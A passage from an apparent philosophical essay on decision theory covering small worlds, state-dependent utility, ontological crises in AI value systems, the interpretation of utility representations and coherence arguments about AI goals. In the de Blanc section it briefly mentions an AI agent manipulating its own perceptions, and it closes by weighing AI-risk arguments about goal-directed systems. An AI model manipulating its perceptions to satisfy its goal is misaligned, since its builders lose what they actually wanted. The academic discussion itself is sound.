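Richard Pettigrew, who defends expected utility, replied in 2015 that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, if the outcomes include the risks that a person has run. One way is to subtract the same amount of utility from every outcome of B to account for having taken B. The ordinary expected utility of B is 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09, so subtracting 0.0999 gives 0.9901, its value in Buchak's theory.

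Since the two theories now fit the same choices, they disagree only about what the person values. If the charge is real, she values a million dollars won by gambling less than a million received for certain. On Buchak's account, she values the two equally but dislikes a gamble that might leave her with nothing. That account is more natural if she has no complaint about the million after winning it. The orthodox account also needs to restrict the charges, because a modeller who can set a separate charge for each gamble can fit any ranking of gambles. The obvious restriction is to calculate the charge from the probabilities by a formula, but r already provides one.

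### Small worlds

Descriptions of states raise similar problems. Savage wanted a state to describe every relevant aspect of the world. Taken literally, this means that a person makes only one decision in her life, which is how to live. Savage thought this idealisation stimulating but highly unrealistic. In practice people use a *small world*, which ignores some distinctions between states in a larger one. The dispatcher's small world has two states, a clear valley road and a flooded one. The *grand world* would also distinguish whether the van is about to break down, whether the farmer's neighbour can lend him a tractor, and everything else that could matter to the dispatcher.

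*Making decisions in large worlds* recounts two proverbs that Savage used to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) emphasises that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage used these words about planning an entire life in advance, and he added that even a picnic is too complicated to plan that way. He therefore recommended thinking about relatively simple problems in isolation, but he admitted that he had no criteria for choosing them and thought the choice was probably a matter of judgement and experience.

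Savage tried to say what makes a small world satisfactory once someone has chosen it. It isn't enough for a person's preferences in the small world to satisfy his postulates, because the probabilities derived from it may still differ from those of the grand world. He called a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*.

Suppose the dispatcher thinks the valley road has a 0.2 chance of flooding tomorrow. An analyst who doesn't know this measures her probability by offering bets, as Savage proposed. The prize is a van hire voucher valid only tomorrow. It will save her £40 if the road floods and £10 if it stays clear, and she values each pound equally. The analyst's model, however, treats "a voucher" as a single outcome, whether or not the road floods.

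The dispatcher is indifferent between a voucher if the road floods and a voucher if a fair coin lands heads. The bet on the flood is worth 0.2 × £40 = £8 to her. A voucher is worth £16 to her on average, so the bet on the coin is also worth £8. The analyst concludes from her indifference that her probability for a flood is 0.5.

He can't detect the mistake from her choices over vouchers, because she prefers more vouchers to fewer in either state, and the number at stake never changes which event she would rather bet on. But the mistake matters, because under the utility function he fitted to her earlier deliveries, sending the truck is better whenever the chance of a flood is below 0.35. She should therefore send the truck if the chance is 0.2 and the van if it is 0.5.

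A finer model would replace "a voucher" with the amount of money saved, and would recover the 0.2. But that model is also a small world. Money may be worth more to her on a flooded day, and the analyst would need an even larger model to check this. Savage saw this difficulty, and *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes his admission that his solution seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously".

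Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that together make a small world safe to use. Let u₁ be the utility of the things that the agent has considered and u₂ the utility of everything else. Total utility must have the form

u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂,

where k is a constant for which 1 + k × u₁ and 1 + k × u₂ are always positive. The events she has considered must also be statistically independent of those she hasn't, although this is unnecessary if k is zero. Under these conditions, the best plan in the small world is part of a best plan in the larger one. Someone who cares only about her total money satisfies the condition on utility if her aversion to risk stays the same however rich she is. The voucher violates independence, because the analyst ignored the demand for vans, which depends on whether the road floods.

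The agent can't check these conditions when she decides, because they concern things she hasn't thought of. An outsider might be able to check them, or she might do so later, when she knows more.

Modica instead does without the grand world. His agent suspects that her model leaves something out but doesn't know what. She may therefore rank an outcome differently from an act that seems certain to produce it. Under his axioms, the value of such an act lies between the outcome's value and that of some middling outcome. If a middling outcome is worth 0 and a prompt delivery is worth 10, a plan that seems to guarantee prompt delivery might be worth 9. The weight on the outcome's value, here 0.9, reflects how far she trusts her model. This is a reasonable way to allow for ignorance, but it doesn't identify the missing distinction, so it wouldn't show the analyst that his 0.5 should have been 0.2.

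### Trading probability against utility

The analyst went wrong by assuming that a voucher has the same utility in every state. Savage's theorem delivers unique probabilities only with that assumption about outcomes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much depends on it, using an example about dollars and yen. Suppose that tomorrow the yen will be either strong or weak, and that a yen will buy four times as many dollars if it is strong. Here are two descriptions of one agent, where x stands for the utility of any given dollar prize when dollars have a constant value:

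| | Strong yen | Weak yen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, if dollars have a constant value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the dollar prize | x | x |
| Probability, if yen have a constant value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the same dollar prize | 0.625x | 2.5x |

Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, each state contributes the same amount to an act's expected utility under either description. Suppose an act yields a dollar prize with x = 10 if the yen is strong and x = 4 if it is weak. With constant dollars, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. With constant yen, it is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7. The two descriptions rank every act identically, so observing choices between such acts could not distinguish them.

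The number 0.8 isn't special. We can replace the states' probabilities p with any other probabilities q that give zero to the same states, if we also multiply the utilities in each state by p/q. We can't choose the right description by simplicity either, because someone who keeps accounts in yen will find the second one simpler.

Savage's answer was to describe outcomes so fully that their value could not depend on the state of the world. An outcome would be a state of the person, including anything she might be concerned about. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann objected with the example of a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because money will mean little to him if she dies. We could include her survival in the outcomes, but then one outcome is "having $100 with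 my wife alive", and Savage's theorem requires the man to rank acts that produce this outcome in the state where she has died. Savage conceded in their correspondence that the outcomes he had described were not ultimate, and wrote that an ultimate analysis "might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist" (quoted in Modica).

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also objects to making an agent rank acts she believes are impossible, and favours a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In that framework, the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she will do, and can leave out any she considers impossible. The husband can rank "she lives and I have $100" without imagining it in a world where she is dead. But the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not generally yield unique probabilities either, unless one adds something such as a utility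 function without upper or lower limits, or the agent's direct judgements of which events are more probable.

Most of us would probably use direct judgements to settle the case of the yen. If the agent has followed the exchange rate for years, has seen a strong yen about half the time, and says the probability of a strong yen is 0.5, we have a good reason to prefer the description with constant dollars. This is a good reason only if her beliefs are more than a summary of her bets.

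Another kind of behaviour could help. If a dollar is worth more to her when the yen is weak, then being about to receive more dollars gives her more reason to try to weaken the yen. The economist Jacques Drèze built a theory on choices of this kind. Savage's framework excludes them, because it assumes that acts can't influence states.

### Values defined over a model that someone replaces

An agent may adopt a new description of the world after someone has defined its goal in terms of the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. His example is a program that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the program switches to quantum physics, its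 new model may contain nothing that matches its old concept of an atom, leaving its goal without a clear meaning.

Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and the agent's perceptions are only a proxy that it might manipulate.

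De Blanc looks instead for a pair of translations between the models. Both models have a finite number of states, and each predicts how an action changes the state and what the agent will then observe. One translation, φ, takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the other goes the opposite way. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for observations as well as actions. His program adds up all the discrepancies, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the translations with the smallest total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ takes it to.

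He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second place with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what almost anyone would want.

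The corridor is an easy test, because the agent can see the right-hand end in both models. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, which is one step from the left end and two steps from the right. No place in the longer corridor is both. The translation gives the second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5, so the agent will stand one step from the left. If the programmer wanted it two steps from the right, perhaps because there is a window there, it will be in the wrong place. The structure of the two models doesn't show which she meant. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he hoped it would start a discussion of the problem.

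In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth described a related difficulty, which he called the *pointers problem*. What people value is often something in their own model of the world that they never observe directly. The dispatcher wants farmers not to feel let down. She infers whether they do from a tone of voice or a lost order, but pleasant voices on the telephone wouldn't satisfy her if the farmers still felt let down. If she hands the job to a program with a different model of the world, something in that model has to correspond to a farmer's being let down, and Wentworth asks what, if anything, would.

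Sometimes nothing in an agent's new model of the world corresponds to what it valued in the old one. A medieval physician tried to balance his patients' four humours, which do not exist. He presumably valued the balance because he thought it kept people healthy, so he could give up the humours and keep the goal of health. Someone who has devoted her life to pleasing a spirit that does not exist has no such further goal to keep if she valued pleasing it for its own sake. A translation like de Blanc's would still assign a value to every state of her new model, but she might reasonably say that none of those states is what she wanted.

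Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, requires less than a full translation. In his theory, an agent's concepts of states can be incomplete or too coarse. His example is a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power station. If the planner never thinks of a tsunami, his states are incomplete. If he thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, they are too coarse. Concepts of outcomes can have either defect too.

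Dietrich gives six axioms for how preferences should change as awareness changes, and derives rules for revising probabilities and utilities. The probabilities of events that survive the change stay in proportion. If the planner gave a calm year 0.6 and an earthquake 0.4, and now gives a tsunami with no earthquake 0.1, the other two become 0.54 and 0.36. The utilities of surviving outcomes may change only in their zero point and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If expensive electricity used to lie 40 per cent of the way from a blackout to cheap electricity, it still does. A further rule keeps the probabilities that represent objective risks fixed. In earlier theories by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, and by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, only the probabilities changed. Dietrich finds that the utilities generally have to change too, and that no choice of scale can avoid this.

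These rules are plausible, but they apply only to what survives a change. Suppose the dispatcher has treated "the part arrives after 14 hours" as one outcome, and then realises that some farmers have an idle machine and others don't mind waiting. The old outcome has split into two, and the rule for surviving outcomes doesn't determine how she should value either. If only two outcomes survive a change, the rule preserves only their order. When a new model replaces every outcome in the old one, as quantum physics might for de Blanc's program, the rule doesn't constrain the new utilities.

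## Whether a utility representation describes a state of mind

Dietrich's rules for revising utilities apply to a planner who has utilities to revise. The representation theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, someone could describe her as maximising expected utility. They don't establish that the description is true of her mind, so they don't establish that anybody has utilities to revise.

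### The missing premise

The inference from the dispatcher's preferences to her values has three premises:

1. Her preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If they do, there is a probability function p and a utility function u, unique apart from the scale of u, such that she ranks acts as a maximiser of expected utility with those beliefs and desires would.
3. If p and u represent her preferences in this way, they describe what she believes and how much she values each outcome.

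It follows that u is what she values. The first premise is a claim about her, and Allais's lotteries are a reason to doubt that it holds for people in general. The second is a mathematical result, but the third is not part of any theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, call the third premise *Representation Accuracy*, following the philosopher David Christensen.

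They point out that we can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't a human teller. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose that Holmes maximises expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still prefers, and takes, the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same p and u as before the blow, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

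One might object that nobody could be in this condition, because a man who reliably protects Adler must want her safe. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection assumes the connection between desire and preference that the third premise asserts. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the connection holds in real people, since the case shows only that the theorem doesn't establish it.

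There is some evidence that the connection is loose. Christensen observes that beliefs and desires also affect emotions such as fear and anger, which affect what people do. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

Arguments about how people *ought* to choose have the same gap. Suppose that, given what Jones really believes and desires, he would maximise expected utility by drinking a glass of whisky. Instead, he pours it down the sink. If all his other preferences fit those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, he still satisfies every axiom. So even if everyone ought to satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that Jones ought to do what best serves his own desires.

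### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

The theorem's probability function is unique only among descriptions that use probabilities and the expected utility rule. The philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed other kinds of description in 2000.

Take the wet morning when the dispatcher's probability for a flood was 0.4. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that an impossible event scores 1 and a certain event scores 10:

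| | Valley road clear | Valley road flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New score, b | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Utility of the truck | −140 | −340 |
| Utility of the van | −210 | −210 |

These scores are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11, while the certainty that the road is either clear or flooded scores 10. To preserve her choices we also have to change how she combines beliefs with utilities. Let the value of an act be the sum of (b − 1) × u over the states. Then

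- the truck is worth 5.4 × (−140) + 3.6 × (−340) = −1,980,
- the van is worth 5.4 × (−210) + 3.6 × (−210) = −1,890.

Both are nine times the expected utilities of −220 and −210, so the van still wins. Since b − 1 is always 9p, the result is nine times the expected utility for any act in any decision. (Multiplying utilities by b instead would not work. If the chance of a flood were 0.33, it would switch her from the truck to the van.) With dollars and yen, a change in the probabilities made up for a change in the utilities, but here the utilities stay the same and the change in the rule makes up for the change in the beliefs.

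The function b plausibly expresses the same beliefs as p in different units. Meacham and Weisberg use a function that is harder to dismiss as a change of units, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which gives an impossible event −1, an even chance 0, and a certainty infinity. It keeps events in order of likelihood but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The score rises by 0.5 when p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but by 5 when p goes from 0.8 to 0.9.

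They use this function against Christensen, who had tried to do without Representation Accuracy. He replaced it with the norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on the first to the same prize depending on the second. He argued that someone who obeys both this norm and the axioms must have probabilistic beliefs. But the norm concerns only which events she is more confident of, so she can obey it with beliefs on the distorted scale.

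Zynda's own response is that only the features common to all the representations are real. The dispatcher really thinks a clear road more likely than a flooded one, but the 0.2 difference is an artefact of one way of writing her beliefs down. On this view it makes no sense to require that her beliefs obey the probability axioms, though we can still require weaker, purely comparative conditions. For example, if she thinks A more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, she should think "A or C" more likely than "B or C".

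Meacham and Weisberg object that differences of degree explain things that a ranking alone can't. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might take a little longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The obvious explanation is that your confidence differs a lot in the first case and only a little in the second. Comparisons between people raise the same problem, since one person may assert something that another doesn't say because she is less sure of it.

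Zynda's position is more defensible here than they allow. Every representation preserves the dispatcher's comparisons between a flood and lists of coin-toss sequences. We can therefore measure how much more likely she considers one event than another by counting the sequences that make up the difference, without treating any number for her confidence as real. But this works only for someone whose comparisons are as fine as Savage's postulates require. Most people have no opinion about whether a flood is more likely than 409 sequences out of 1,024, yet their confidence still seems to come in degrees.

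### Psychology or definition

Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who relies on the Representation Accuracy premise must treat it as either a claim about psychology or a definition. They argue that we have no good evidence for the psychological claim, and that the definition makes the theory uninteresting.

The strongest psychological claim is that real people satisfy the axioms and that p and u describe their beliefs and desires. Ordinary shopping habits count against this. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the drive and the saving are the same. They could still be maximising utility if they take special pleasure in a large percentage off, but if every such impulse counts towards utility, nobody could fail to maximise it.

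The more cautious claim that p and u are approximately right faces the problem that rival theories at the same level of abstraction predict choices better. One is prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities. Some defenders of expected utility dispute this evidence, but even if they are right, an approximation isn't the exact account of belief and desire that the theorem seemed to provide.

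The most cautious claim is that p and u *would* describe us if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Nobody has met people with such preferences, so no experiment contradicts the claim and nothing supports it. Meacham and Weisberg compare it with the claim that perfect utilitarians would be free of bodily desires. Perfect utilitarians might lack those desires, or they might have ordinary desires and enough willpower to resist them.

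If we define a person's utility as the u that the theorem assigns to her, nobody can use the advice to maximise expected utility. Anyone who violates the axioms has no utility function, and everyone else already maximises theirs. The definition would also be an odd improvement on our everyday idea of desire, because most people violate the axioms and would therefore have no desires.

The second half of the dilemma is less serious than it seems. The definition makes the instruction to maximise empty, but the axioms are still demanding, and people can violate them. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem is then irrelevant, because we assumed the axioms at the start. Their reply overlooks a practical use of the theorem. Someone who accepts the axioms and values Bangkok at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff can calculate how she should rank any lottery over her three cities, including those too complicated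 to judge intuitively. She can do this without believing that 3/4 measures anything in her mind.

### Four accounts of preference

The dispute so far has been about what lies behind preferences, but theorists also disagree about what a preference is.

The economist Paul Samuelson began what became *revealed preference theory* in 1938. He tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from people's choices, without mentioning utility. He needed little more than the rule now known as the weak axiom: someone who buys one basket of goods when she could afford another doesn't also buy the second when she could afford the first. Suppose loaves cost £1 and cheeses £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two loaves and four cheeses. She could have bought six loaves and two cheeses for the same money. If the two prices swap the next week and she buys the six loaves and two cheeses for £14, she breaks the rule,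 because her first basket would now cost only £8. Later economists worked out when a whole pattern of choices can be represented by a ranking.

The word "revealed" can mean, on a strict view, that a preference *is* a pattern of choice, or, on a milder one, that choices are evidence of a preference distinct from them. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a strict line in 2008, in a defence of what they called "mindless economics". *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes them as holding that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

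The usual objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example from Guala's *Preferences*, Tony prefers the restaurant Vesuvio to Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent thinks both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice but have different preferences, and we can't tell what either prefers unless we know what he believes. A defender of the strict view can reply that preferences are choices between options *as the chooser understands them*, so Tony is choosing Bella Napoli over a restaurant he believes is closed. This is a good reply, but it brings beliefs back into a theory that was meant to avoid mental states.

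Dietrich and List also think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman considers preference a state of mind. He defines it as a *total comparative evaluation*, meaning that someone prefers a to b if she judges a to be better after taking into account everything she considers relevant. This is close to what many people mean by "preference" when they are choosing carefully. Hausman's definition makes the completeness axiom very demanding, because to satisfy it a person must have compared every pair of options she might ever face. He concedes that this would be a remarkable intellectual achievement.

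Dietrich and List also treat preferences as mental states, but they set weaker conditions for what counts as one. A later version of their article draws on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does for the agent. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences motivate action. (Guala reports that they hold only a weak form of this view, in which playing the role is a sign of a mental state and not what makes it one.) Dietrich and List argue by analogy with physics that preferences are real. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories refer to them. The best economic theories refer to beliefs and desires, so Dietrich and List conclude that we should accept those as well, unless we have special reasons to doubt the theories.

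This argument supports the existence of preferences better than it supports any particular u. Prospect theory also refers to what people value, but it assigns them different functions. Since an agent with b and the altered rule makes the same choices as one with p, predicting choices correctly can't show which beliefs the agent actually holds.

Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, not behaviour or states of mind. Calling salt soluble describes what it does in water without describing how. Similarly, saying that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza describes what he does when he thinks he is being offered some. The process that leads him to refuse can vary. After food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni once because his stomach turns, once because he remembers being ill, and later out of habit.

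The how need not be psychological at all. Guala compares someone choosing between three cars with a university committee choosing between three candidates:

| Ranking, best first | Car buyer | Hiring committee |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Comfort | First member |
| Z, X, Y | Speed | Second member |
| Y, Z, X | Price | Third member |

To save effort, a car buyer compares cars two at a time and takes whichever is better in most respects. University rules make a committee compare candidates in pairs and vote. Both end up choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Presenting the cars differently might remove the buyer's cycle, which comes from a mental short cut, but only changing the rules would remove the committee's. A functionalist could say that the committee has a mind. Guala replies that this would matter to economists only if a single science explained the preferences of people, committees,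 crabs and robots, which he thinks unlikely.

### Okasha's division of labour

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers the mentalist interpretation, on which beliefs and utilities are psychologically real, when the aim is to describe what people do. When the aim is to say what they should do, he argues that we can't do without the behaviourist interpretation, on which beliefs and utilities merely represent preferences.

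If a utility function u only summarises a dispatcher's choices, then "she sent the van because it had the higher expected utility" means only that she tends to send vans on mornings like this. The sentence gives a cause only if something in her corresponds to u.

Suppose that desires have strengths, and that a traveller's desires to visit Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have strengths of 0, 36 and 100. She ranks lotteries by the average of the *square roots* of these numbers, which are 0, 6 and 10. Offered either Bangkok for certain or a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, she takes Bangkok, because 6 is more than 5. The coin toss has the higher average strength of desire, at 50 compared with 36. Yet she satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the utility function they give her is the square root of the strength of her desire.

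So the axioms support only the requirement that some function fit an agent's preferences, which is the behaviourist's version of the norm. They don't support telling her to maximise the average strength of her desires. A mentalist who wants that stronger version needs a separate argument for averaging. Meacham and Weisberg would look for one as moral philosophers do, by weighing the norm's advantages and disadvantages and testing it against our judgements about particular cases.

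### Coffee, tea and the important meeting

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, rejects the first half of Okasha's view. She accepts that we want to explain choices by beliefs and desires, but argues that the behavioural interpretation serves this purpose better.

Suppose a woman drinks coffee most mornings but tea one morning, although both are in the house. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting. This is a good explanation, and it cites *coarse-grained* attitudes, which concern the taste of coffee and being calm, regardless of other circumstances. As with Sen's apples, a decision model has to split "coffee" and "tea" into *fine-grained* outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a day with no important meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate. A mentalist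 who takes the preferences in the model to be states of mind therefore has to credit her with attitudes to these fine-grained outcomes.

Thoma makes two complaints about such attitudes. The first is that they explain very little. Suppose an adult asks a child why she swapped one trading card for another, and the child replies, "Because I preferred it." The adult wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, or completed a set. Even a full description of the card and the circumstances wouldn't show which features the child chose the card for and which she put up with.

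Another objection is that people often have no views about fully specified outcomes. Someone half asleep in the morning thinks of delicious coffee and makes some, without forming a view about having coffee with no meeting and time to spare. Many psychologists describe choice in a similar way. In one theory, a person attends to one feature of an option at a time and adds up the impressions until one option passes a threshold, and may never consider all the features that could have mattered. The choice can still be intentional and rational. The coffee drinker acts for a reason, and if taste does matter more to them than caffeine, they do what best serves their desires.

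A mentalist might suggest that unconscious weighing produces the fine-grained attitude, since otherwise the consistency of an agent's choices would be a mystery. Thoma replies that the weighing could just as well produce the choice directly, so adding an attitude between them explains nothing further. People may also have learned habits that keep their choices consistent, such as thinking twice about coffee before a meeting.

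The behavioural interpretation avoids these problems because it takes the preferences in the model to be choices, actual or hypothetical. An analyst can still notice that the drinker chooses tea when she has meetings and infer that she wants to be calm. Her choices are as good a guide to her desires as her fine-grained preferences would be if she acts on those preferences, and if she acts against them, they don't explain what she did. The model applies equally well to careful people, half-asleep people, and the rats and pigeons whose behaviour economists have also studied.

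This fits the dispatcher well. The analyst's formula is evidence of her wish not to let customers down, which is part of her mind, though the formula itself is not.

The best reply for a mentalist is that people can have a preference without having thought about it. Most people who get out of bed in the morning believe that the floor will hold them, though they have never considered the question. Similarly, the coffee drinker can prefer coffee on an ordinary morning, all things considered, without ever having weighed the alternatives. Her preference may consist in the strengths of her wishes, rather than in a further event between those wishes and her reaching for the jar. The behavioural interpretation also depends on something like this, because it counts hypothetical choices. She would have made tea today if she had had a meeting, and something about her must make that true.

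Facts about an agent's state of mind can go beyond any record of its choices. Dietrich and List consider two explanations of the behaviour of Sen's dinner guest. She may be following a norm of politeness, or she may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. Both explanations can fit every choice she makes. Still, what she would honestly report about her reasons may depend on which is true, and one may cohere better with the rest of her conduct.

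This reply shows that desires are real and have strengths, which Thoma needn't deny. It gives less support to the claim that u describes a state of mind, because u assigns a total to each fine-grained outcome, and agents seem to differ in whether they have those totals in mind. The same formula fits a dispatcher who adds £20 an hour to each quote on a notepad before she phones, and one who pictures a stranded farmer and rings for a van. The first has the totals in mind, but the second may not.

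### When utility has to be real

Many uses of utility functions don't depend on anything in the agent's head resembling u. An economist can forecast how much bread a town will buy at a higher price, and a biologist can fit a demand curve to mice that work for their water. The repair firm can estimate next year's bill for vans if its customers stay much the same. A person can also check her own preferences for consistency, or work out a hard choice from several easy ones, using only those preferences.

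Causal explanations need something real to refer to, and so do predictions about what would happen if somebody tampered with the source of the preferences. It can be a worry about a farmer rather than a number for each delivery. The car buyer and the committee have the same preference cycle, and a manager who wants to remove it has to know whether it comes from a mind or a rule book.

Advice about how to get what one wants also requires real desires. Given the p and u that the theorem assigns to him, Holmes is already doing everything right. Only an adviser who knew what he had come to desire since the blow to his head could tell him that he was failing to get it. An adviser who asks a client how strongly she wants each outcome and recommends the option with the highest average also needs those strengths to be real and a reason to average them. Anyone who wants to give the last seat on a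 flight to the person who would gain most needs strengths of desire that can be compared between people, which neither theorem provides.

Finally, an employer may want a successor to do what the dispatcher would have done in cases she never faced. The fitted formula will not be enough, because it already gives the wrong answer for the farmer who can wait until tomorrow.

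## What behaviour can and cannot show about an agent's objective

An employer who wants the dispatcher's successor to choose as she would have done must rely mostly on her past behaviour. It is easy to find an objective that her behaviour maximised, because any behaviour maximises some objective. For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what happened in her year at the firm, and 0 to every other possible history. Whatever she did, no alternative open to her would have had a higher utility.

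A slightly different function works when luck affects what happens. It gives the agent a point whenever the agent takes the action it would in fact take after everything that has happened so far. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) applies this function to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each earns a point at every step, which is the most any agent could earn, yet none seems to have a goal in the ordinary sense.

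The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rule out some patterns of preference, but most of them concern lotteries, and nobody can offer the dispatcher a coin toss between two complete versions of her year. Shah points out that when each choice leads to a known history, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories. A ranking that puts the actual history first and all the others tied for second is transitive, so in this case the axioms are consistent with anything she does.

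### What a restriction adds

The claim that an agent maximises utility becomes informative once the modeller limits what utility can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on where a traveller ends up and how much money she has left, and that more money is better. Then a traveller who maximises utility never pays for a round trip, because staying at home would leave her in the same place with more money. If utility could depend on her whole history, the round trip could have the highest utility, and paying for it would be consistent with maximising utility.

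Even if an agent's utility function is assumed to depend only on snapshots of the world, an observer learns very little from a single one-way trip, since the traveller may have wanted to be wherever it took her. To learn more, the observer has to see what she does from other starting points or at other prices. The assumption also excludes things people care about. A chess player may want to win without cheating, and the final position on the board can be the same whether or not she cheated. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited in this way.

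A modeller can instead require the function to have a short description. Suppose a device receives one of two signals each day for 20 days and responds each time with one of two actions, which may depend on every signal so far. It could face 2,097,150 different sequences of signals, so there are 2^2,097,150 possible policies. Fewer than 2^101 functions have a description of 100 bits or less. If each function has one best policy, only a tiny fraction of the policies are best for a function that short.

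A randomly generated table of actions will almost certainly fail this test, because the function that fits it is about as long as the table. The twitching robot passes, because "one point per twitch" is very short. A short function therefore need not be a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah does expect an agent that computes its actions from an internal utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, but behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent works this way.

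### A money pump and what it assumes

Coherence arguments are attempts to learn more from behaviour by looking for self-defeating choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. Suppose she starts in San Jose with $100, each ride costs $20, and she always thinks the city she prefers is worth the fare. She rides to San Francisco, then Oakland, then back to San Jose, where she has $40 left. If she had stayed in San Jose, she would still have $100.

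Staying put therefore dominates her strategy. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits someone in this way a money pump. The example depends on several assumptions:

- She cares about which city she is in and how much money she has, but not about the ride. People who fly to Paris for a weekend also come home with less money, and they have lost nothing if they enjoyed Paris.
- Her preferences stay the same. She might want to be in San Francisco for lunch and in Oakland for dinner.
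- Someone actually offers her the rides.
- She thinks only one ride ahead. Suppose she knows that these three rides are the only ones on offer, in that order. She can predict that if she goes on to Oakland, she will end up back in San Jose. She prefers San Francisco to San Jose, so she takes the first ride and stops there, having spent $20 on a move that she wanted.

More elaborate money pumps can work even on people who know all the offers in advance. They still depend on the first assumption, because an observer can't say that the traveller has lost anything without some account of what she wants.

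### Does coherence imply goals?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that agents should make decisions by expected utility because an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities gives up things it wants and gets nothing in return. He has also argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any such flaw that people could easily predict in an advanced AI. On this view, people should expect such a system's behaviour to look coherent to them.

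Shah accepts that an advanced AI system will look coherent but denies that this shows it has goals, because any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. A system could predict the world extremely well and still only twitch, if its predictions had no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from coherence.

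The same point applies to the common argument that a powerful system will do terrible harm if its utility function is even slightly wrong. The argument is plausible when the function describes a goal and leaves out something important, but not for every function on histories. For example, if a designer accidentally assigns a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the resulting harm is a sore toe.

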